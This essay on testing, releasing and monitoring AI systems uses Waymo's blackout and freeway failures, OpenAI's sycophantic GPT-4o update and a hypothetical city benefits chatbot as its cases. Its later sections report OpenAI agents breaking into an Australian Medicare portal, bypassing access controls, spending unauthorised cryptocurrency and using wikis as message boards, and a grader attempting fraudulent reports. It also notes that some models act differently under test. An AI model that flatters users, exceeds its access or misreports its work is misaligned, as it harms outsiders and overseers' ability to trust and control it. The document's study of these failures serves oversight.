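Testing one driverless car for longer would not reveal that a fleet could run short of remote staff when many cars need help at once. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car needs remote help 1% of the time, and 20 staff are on duty. If the cars need help independently, about eight need it at any moment, and the chance that more than 20 do is below one in 10,000. If a blackout raises the 1% to 10%, about 80 cars need help at once and 60 have to wait.

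On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at the junctions.

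Waymo (2026) says in a filing to the state regulator that the backlog began at about 5 pm and the company suspended service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these were ordinary traffic delays, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself.

Someone had to move the rest. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a March 2026 hearing, reports at least 63 such cases. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, not cars. At least three vehicles hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

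The failures also made each other worse. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if remote help handles each car separately. The outage disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

The benefits chatbot could fail in the same way. If the city's payments didn't arrive one morning, thousands of residents would open the chatbot at once, and those it couldn't help would all phone the same few advisers. A pilot with 40 residents wouldn't reveal this, but a drill or a simple calculation could.

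### People adapt to the system

Developers usually test a system on cases from a world that doesn't yet contain it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is *performative* if making it changes the thing it predicts. The two quantities to compare are the average error in testing and the average error after release:

error in testing = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D₀

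error after release = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the system's settings, z for a case it meets, ℓ for the size of its error on that case, and E for the average. D₀ is the range of cases before release, and D(θ) is the range after release, which depends on θ because people respond to what the system does. A test on old cases measures the average error over D₀, but users experience the average error over D(θ).

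Suppose the city's chatbot tells residents how long they will wait at the benefits office on Tuesdays. Residents currently expect 50 minutes, so many stay away, and the real wait is 20. Suppose also that the wait follows this rule:

real wait = 60 − 0.8 × expected wait

A forecast of 20 minutes matches past data exactly. Once every resident sees and believes it, more of them come, and the wait rises to 60 − 0.8 × 20 = 44 minutes. If the city updates the forecast to 44, fewer people come and the wait falls to about 25. With further updates, the forecast and the wait converge at about 33 minutes. If people reacted so strongly that each extra minute in the forecast cut the wait by more than a minute, every update would make the swings larger.

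A small trial would miss most of this. If only 5% of residents saw the first forecast, the wait would rise from 20 minutes to about 21, and the forecast would look very accurate.

Once workers on Freelancer.com had an AI tool for writing cover letters, employers relied less on well-matched letters. A developer who had tested the tool on old applications would therefore have overestimated how much it would help.

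People can also start using a system for something new after its release. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Developers can't estimate the effects of a use that nobody has thought of yet, although they can estimate how people will respond to a forecast by showing different forecasts to people in different places.

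### The ChatGPT update that users liked

A test can also include the harm and still give a good result, because the harm improves the score. This happened in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory and users' feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for replies like those users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

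Before release, OpenAI ran its usual automatic tests, and the results were generally good. It also ran a small A/B test, in which some users got the new version and others kept the old one. Those with the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

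OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's unease. It released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

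More test users would not have helped, because OpenAI would only have measured their approval more precisely. A thumbs-up records someone's reaction to a reply as they read it. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. To fix this, the company said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

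Sycophancy was visible within days, but its effects on people's lives might not be. Someone who left a job or stopped taking medicine on a flattering chatbot's advice might not regret it for months. For harms like these, testers can't make up for a short test by recruiting more people. A thousand people using a chatbot for a month add up to 83 years of use, but none has used it for more than a month. Adding up miles works for measuring car crashes because a crash can happen on any mile, but adding up different people's months of use won't reveal a dependence that takes a year to form.

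Test results can also mislead because some models recognise that they are in a test and behave differently.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge set out a dilemma in which a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on and the technology is hard to change later. All the limits above contribute to this dilemma, which underlies van de Poel's argument about social experiments.

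The dilemma is hard to escape because the wide use that makes rare harms, shared shocks and adaptation visible also leads people to give up the alternatives. If all the city's residents switch to the chatbot, the city may close its telephone line and lose the advisers who knew how to run it. It may then have no other service to return to when the chatbot's worst faults appear.

One reply, which Collingridge favoured, is to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. OpenAI could withdraw its update within about a day because it still had the old version. To be able to withdraw its chatbot, the city has to keep paying for a telephone line that fewer and fewer people use and that its finance department will want to cut. Withdrawing the chatbot also doesn't undo the harm it has already done, such as a resident losing her home after missing an appeal.

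Releasing slowly, in stages, is a good defence against rare harms because it reduces the number of people harmed between the first case and the developer's response. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations still takes about 100,000 conversations to appear, whether the release is fast or slow. But if the developer needs three days to respond, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have about 3,000 cases of that harm in that time. With 1% of the traffic, it would have about 30.

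Gradual release works less well against the other problems. Waymo's confirmation checks worked during smaller outages, but that success did not reliably predict how they would perform in a larger one. OpenAI's A/B test was itself a small release, and its results were misleading because the company was measuring users' approval. Expanding more slowly would have helped only if OpenAI had also listened to its uneasy testers.

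The third reply is to demand proof of safety before release. Koopman, a specialist in driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, made a narrower version of this demand after the blackout. According to LexisNexis, he argued that regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't require some proof that the companies could handle an earthquake. A company can meet a demand like that by calculating how many cars would need help at the same time, running a drill with the fire service, and showing that staff can clear a blocked street.

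A general demand for proof before release is much harder to meet. Nobody could have driven RAND's 275 million miles in private at a reasonable cost, and delay also harms people. If Waymo's comparison is right, its cars have avoided about 840 crashes with injuries while the company gathered evidence. Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that releasing slightly safer cars early could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Waymo benefits from this argument, but the crash record supports it for city streets.

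The argument is weaker for a system with no such record. Releasing a benefits chatbot early saves nobody if the leaflet and telephone line already work for many residents, and it might double the number of wrongly abandoned claims. The most sensible approach is to require proof of safety for every serious scenario that someone can name, then release slowly and keep the old service running in case of problems nobody foresaw. The organisation should wait longer where people already have a tolerable alternative.

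### What people foresaw before release

None of the harms in the cases above was clearly unforeseeable. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. San Francisco transport and fire officials had recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping and blocking traffic before the state approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Most of the early reports concerned Cruise, a rival company, but in comments on the draft approval, the city's transport agency (SFMTA) and two other local bodies warned that Waymo's record had since worsened too. San Francisco's power cuts and earthquakes were also well known. At most, the speed at which the checks piled up was a surprise, and Waymo could have estimated that from the size of its fleet.

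After the blackout, Waymo set up alerts for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. New state rules will let local officials keep driverless cars out of emergency areas, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). Both measures would have been possible before December 2025.

Waymo's trouble on freeways is a different kind of failure, because the company knew about the hazard and tried to fix it. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Its safety committee later reviewed six events from 11 and 19 April 2026 in which cars failed to recognise closures and drove past them, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that Waymo stopped its freeway service and recalled its fleet after 13 incidents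 in construction zones.

Waymo's freeway rides returned gradually from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Six days later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company has since paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes this sequence. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Nobody was hurt in the November closure.

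By then, testing before release could cover closed lanes, because Waymo can build one on a test track, though it may not have been able to reproduce every layout that road crews use. The burden of proof should have been higher the second time because the hazard was already known and had occurred before. Waymo's low crash rate did not show that the hazard had been addressed, since the published record covers only surface streets.

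Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. A large company receives thousands, and most describe harms that never happen. To judge fairly whether a harm was foreseeable, an investigator needs to know who raised it and when, what a check would have required, and why nobody did one. The invented city can record this before release by dating each concern on its lists and noting who decided not to test it. If a resident later misses an appeal because of a mistranslated deadline, the city can look up whether an Urdu speaker had warned it. It should also expect surprises, because by its own rough estimate, 42 possible harms are on neither list.

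## Deciding on release and watching what follows

The invented city has results from several tests that measured different things, and it expects some harms that nobody has listed. It must now decide whether to release the chatbot to residents. The decision is easier to defend if, before seeing any results, the team wrote down how much of each harm it would accept, because a team that sees the results first can nearly always choose limits that those results meet.

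### Limits, results and blanks

The team lists each harm from its context brief and impact assessment, and beside it any test that could have detected that harm. Some harms have no such test, and for others the test was too small or involved the wrong people. The team marks all of these as unknown. Suppose it has repaired the faults from red teaming and has these invented results:

| Harm | Limit set in advance | Test that could have detected it | Result | Status |
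|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible residents wrongly abandon a claim | Rise of under 1 percentage point, even at the top of the 95% confidence interval | Controlled study, 2,316 people per group | 30 cases with the chatbot, 23 without: a rise of 0.3 points (−0.3 to 0.9) | Within the limit |
| Somali speakers wrongly abandon a claim | The same | The same study, with 116 Somali speakers per group | 3 cases with the chatbot, 1 without | **Unknown** |
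| Wrong appeal deadline in English | About 1% of answers | Shadow running on 300 calls | No errors, so at most about 1% | Within the limit |
| Wrong appeal deadline in the other five languages | About 1% of answers | None that gives a rate | – | **Unknown** |
| Chatbot reveals someone else's records | No cases | Red teaming, 200 attempts after the repair | No successes | **Unknown**: up to 1.5% of attacks might still work |
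| People who claim by phone wait longer | Two extra days | None, because 12 offices are too few for a trial | – | **Unknown** |
| Residents can no longer claim without the chatbot | No fall in a year | None, because no test lasted a year | – | **Unknown** |

Two of the harms in the last three rows were not tested. The third has a limit of zero, and no number of failed attacks can prove that an attack will never succeed. The lack of any sign of harm in these rows therefore doesn't rule it out. The Somali speakers' results are consistent with anything from no rise to a rise of about five points.

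An unknown harm isn't necessarily a reason to refuse release. The leaflet has blanks too, since nobody has measured how many Somali speakers give up after reading it. What the city should do about a blank depends on how bad the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it. Here it could approve a limited release with these conditions:

- The chatbot opens in English at three of the 12 offices, which the city chooses by lot.
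- It has no access to residents' records, so it can't reveal them.
- Speakers of the other five languages can use it only with an adviser who understands the language and reads every reply.
- Officers take claims in order of arrival. If the average wait for telephone claimants rises by more than two days, the release pauses.
- An adviser phones everyone who leaves without claiming, and the stopping rules from the field trial still apply.
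- Permission ends after six months unless the council votes to renew it.

Restricting the chatbot in the other languages protects their speakers from bad advice but not from a longer queue, so the fourth condition covers everyone. Without the supervised sessions, the city would never learn whether the chatbot works in Somali. The expiry date covers the harms that nobody could test. If there were no such date, a temporary risk could become permanent because nobody reviewed it.

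### Why one combined score can hide a severe harm

Replacing the table with a single score can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 500 of 10,000 eligible residents speak Somali. The chatbot raises the share who claim successfully from 45% to 50% among everyone else but cuts it from 45% to 25% among Somali speakers. The overall rate rises from 45% to 48.75%, even though 100 fewer Somali speakers get their money.

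Giving severe harms more weight helps, but with any finite weight, enough small gains can still cancel out a harm as severe as someone losing their home. NIST's rule of taking the worst of three levels doesn't prevent this either, because NIST still averaged most results within each level.

Setting a separate limit for each harm and group avoids the problem, but it makes a harmless system more likely to fail a limit by chance, just as testing many outcomes in one study makes a false positive more likely. The city should therefore let a single failed limit block the release only for a few severe harms, and investigate any other failure.

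### Who should judge

The developer knows the model best and can fix it fastest, but it also loses money when a release is late and may have no experience of settings such as a benefits office. OpenAI's staff made the final decision on the GPT-4o update that flattered users, and they gave good metrics more weight than their testers' concerns.

The organisation that will run the system knows its users and can change what surrounds the model, such as the order in which officers take claims. But the city wants fewer phone calls, and it depends on its supplier for information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a close parallel in Michigan, where the unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for that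 data, the agency failed to provide a credible and complete set on time.

A regulator can demand evidence, stop a release and notice a fault that recurs across many cities. But few regulators have the staff to examine every chatbot, and much of the new American legislation concerns catastrophes. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to have annual outside audits, but only of catastrophic risks, so the audits won't cover a chatbot that costs some residents £300 each.

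An *independent verification organisation* is an outside body that checks whether a system meets set requirements. A law California passed in September 2026 lets the state recognise such bodies, but nobody has to use one. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to a particular version, use and group of users, so that a pass for one city's chatbot wouldn't carry over to another's. They also want verifiers to be free to report "insufficient evidence", because otherwise a company could avoid a bad result by withholding data.

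Independence is hard to achieve. Developers often choose the evaluators, pay them and control what they see. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but disputes over publishing the findings soon followed. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and many move in the same social circles as the developers' staff. Four people wrote the proposal, all from organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation. They therefore have an interest in more evaluation, though their warnings about capture apply to their own field too.

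*Assurance* starts earlier than a typical audit. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) describe a process in which outside assessors examine how an organisation builds and runs a system as well as what the system produces. They interview everyone from managers to affected communities, score the work against a list of good practices, and recommend improvements. The team tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, then interviewed six experts. The results are early evidence that the method is usable and finds problems, but they don't show that it prevents harm.

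The elected council should decide whether to release the benefits chatbot, because residents can vote the council out and it controls the budget for the telephone line. An independent verifier should check the table, including whether the team has disguised any blanks as passes. Verifiers have no special authority to decide how much harm is acceptable, and Kalkar and colleagues would let lawmakers choose which risks justify intervention. A regulator should be able to overrule the council when a harm is severe and irreversible, because most voters don't claim benefits.

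### Monitoring after release

No one method of monitoring would cover every row of the city's table.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy-preserving analysis: a model labels or summarises conversations, and staff see only grouped results | How common a visible pattern is | What people do after the chat, and patterns too rare to form a group |
| Complaint channels | Harms in the words of the people affected | People who don't know they were harmed, or fear losing their benefits if they complain |
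| Repeated surveys of a random sample | Slow changes in trust or reliance, including among non-users | Rare harms, and people who don't reply |
| Outcome data | Whether claims succeeded, and how long they took | Eligible people who never claimed, and often the cause of a change |
| Incident databases | Faults that similar systems have shown elsewhere | Harms that nobody has made public |

Privacy-preserving analysis can cover far more conversations than any trial. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied it to 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form distorted beliefs, adopt values that weren't really their own, or act in ways they might regret. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations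 more favourably, so a company that relied on ratings to find problems would have checked the wrong conversations.

These figures measure potential harm, as judged by a model, because the researchers couldn't see what users did next. They are also rates per conversation rather than per person. If someone has 20 conversations a month and the risk is the same in each, they have about a 1.5% chance, or one in 65, of having at least one such conversation that month. But the risk is probably concentrated in fewer people, who encounter it repeatedly.

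Analysts can't count harms that nobody has listed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to find unexpected failures from users' responses. This should work well when a user objects, but a resident who believes a wrong deadline will thank the chatbot and leave. The city therefore also needs to compare the deadlines in its transcripts with those in its claims records.

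Incident databases mostly record harms that somebody else has already exposed. The OECD's monitor labels news articles and adds AI-generated summaries. For example, its entry *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data* (2026) is based on tests by The Washington Post. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven choices in designing a reporting system, including who reports, whether they can stay anonymous, whether near misses count, and what happens after a report. The city could count near misses, such as a wrong deadline that an adviser caught, because they are more common than missed appeals and often have the same cause.

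### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

OpenAI's agent incidents show how long a harm can go unreported even when the developer holds the records. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence in Australian time:

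| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
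| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |

In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The delay still mattered, because the agency couldn't repair a weakness it didn't know about. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government then took nine days to pass the news from an inbox to its leaders. The city could check its own complaint channel by sending in a realistic report and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can switch the chatbot off.

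This was one of 19 incidents that OpenAI had published by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and the company found or disclosed many of them months later. In one, a model got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers hadn't given it. Several incidents, including the Medicare breach, happened during training or evaluation, so testing a system before release can itself harm outsiders.

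OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the cases, though it did so under pressure. In early September, after a news report that its agents had taken over a German wiki, it acknowledged that they had used wiki sites as message boards (Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026)). Eleven days later it introduced a voluntary disclosure scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports. On 28 September it apologised to Australians in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

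The 19 cases can't be turned into a rate. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, but nobody outside the company knows how many incidents the review missed. OpenAI now monitors more of this activity automatically. Its guide for customers, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that such monitoring can overlook problems and flag legitimate work.

### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

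Two American states have set deadlines for developers of the most advanced models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Reasonably believing that one has occurred |
| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

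California's deadline comes from Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, and New York's comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes the "reasonable belief" test. A first report after 72 hours will contain less than one after 15 days, but New York lets developers amend it later, so the shorter deadline reduces accuracy only slightly.

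Counted from 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August. OpenAI's email came two weeks after the later date. However, neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look hard for breaches, unless the law also requires monitoring.

Neither law would probably have covered the Medicare breach anyway. They broadly apply to incidents that kill or injure someone, incidents in which a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, and incidents in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The reports would also have gone to officials in California and New York, not Australia. California exempts these reports from its public records law, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley, though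 members of the public can submit their own.

Australia may go further. In *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* that the government has backed all 18 recommendations. Such a rule would have covered the Medicare breach. It would not cover a benefits chatbot that gives wrong advice, so the city would have to write its own rule for that.

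### Turning an incident into a test

Suppose a resident tells the chatbot that her decision letter is dated 03/04. The chatbot reads this as 4 March instead of 3 April and tells her she is too late to appeal, so she gives up. The city first helps her appeal, then searches its transcripts for anyone else who typed an ambiguous date.

Next, the team saves the conversation with the exact version of the chatbot and repeats it until the fault recurs. It then writes a set of similar cases with other dates, other letters and all six languages. The old version should fail some of these cases, because a test that the faulty chatbot passes can't detect the fault. The repaired version must pass every case many times. If the fault appears in 2% of tries, the team needs about 150 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The team adds the cases to the set it runs before every update, and hides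 a few from the developers so that they can't tune the chatbot to pass those.

The team also needs to check the grader. Forlini reports that when OpenAI's model took the hospital-bed data, an automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct. In a later incident, a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings. Someone at the city should therefore read a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

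### Withdrawing a system people depend on

Some faults can't be repaired quickly. If the chatbot is revealing the addresses of people hiding from violent partners, the city should switch it off within minutes. When the harm is less urgent, shutting it down overnight can hurt more people than the fault does.

Suppose that, after a full release, 10,000 residents a month use the chatbot and a fault makes 50 of them miss a payment. If the city shut the chatbot down, the telephone line could take only 6,000 of the 10,000. If 2% of the other 4,000 would miss a payment for lack of help, the shutdown would cause 80 missed payments and prevent 50. If the line could take 9,000, the shutdown would cause only 20. The city therefore needs spare capacity for at least 7,500 residents to withdraw the chatbot without causing more missed payments than it prevents. Until it has hired enough advisers, it could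 switch off the faulty function and send those questions to the telephone line.

Before release, the city should decide who can order the chatbot's withdrawal and which results would trigger it. As in the trial, residents should keep their original claim date after a withdrawal, and an adviser should contact those who have used the chatbot most. Some people depend on a system emotionally as well as practically. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. People who are attached to a system should get notice and support when it is withdrawn, though their attachment isn't a good reason to keep a harmful one running.

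To check that it can still withdraw the system, the city could repeat the pilot's switch-off drill for one ordinary working day every three months. If the telephone line can't handle the calls, the city should stop admitting new users until it has enough advisers to serve existing users by telephone.
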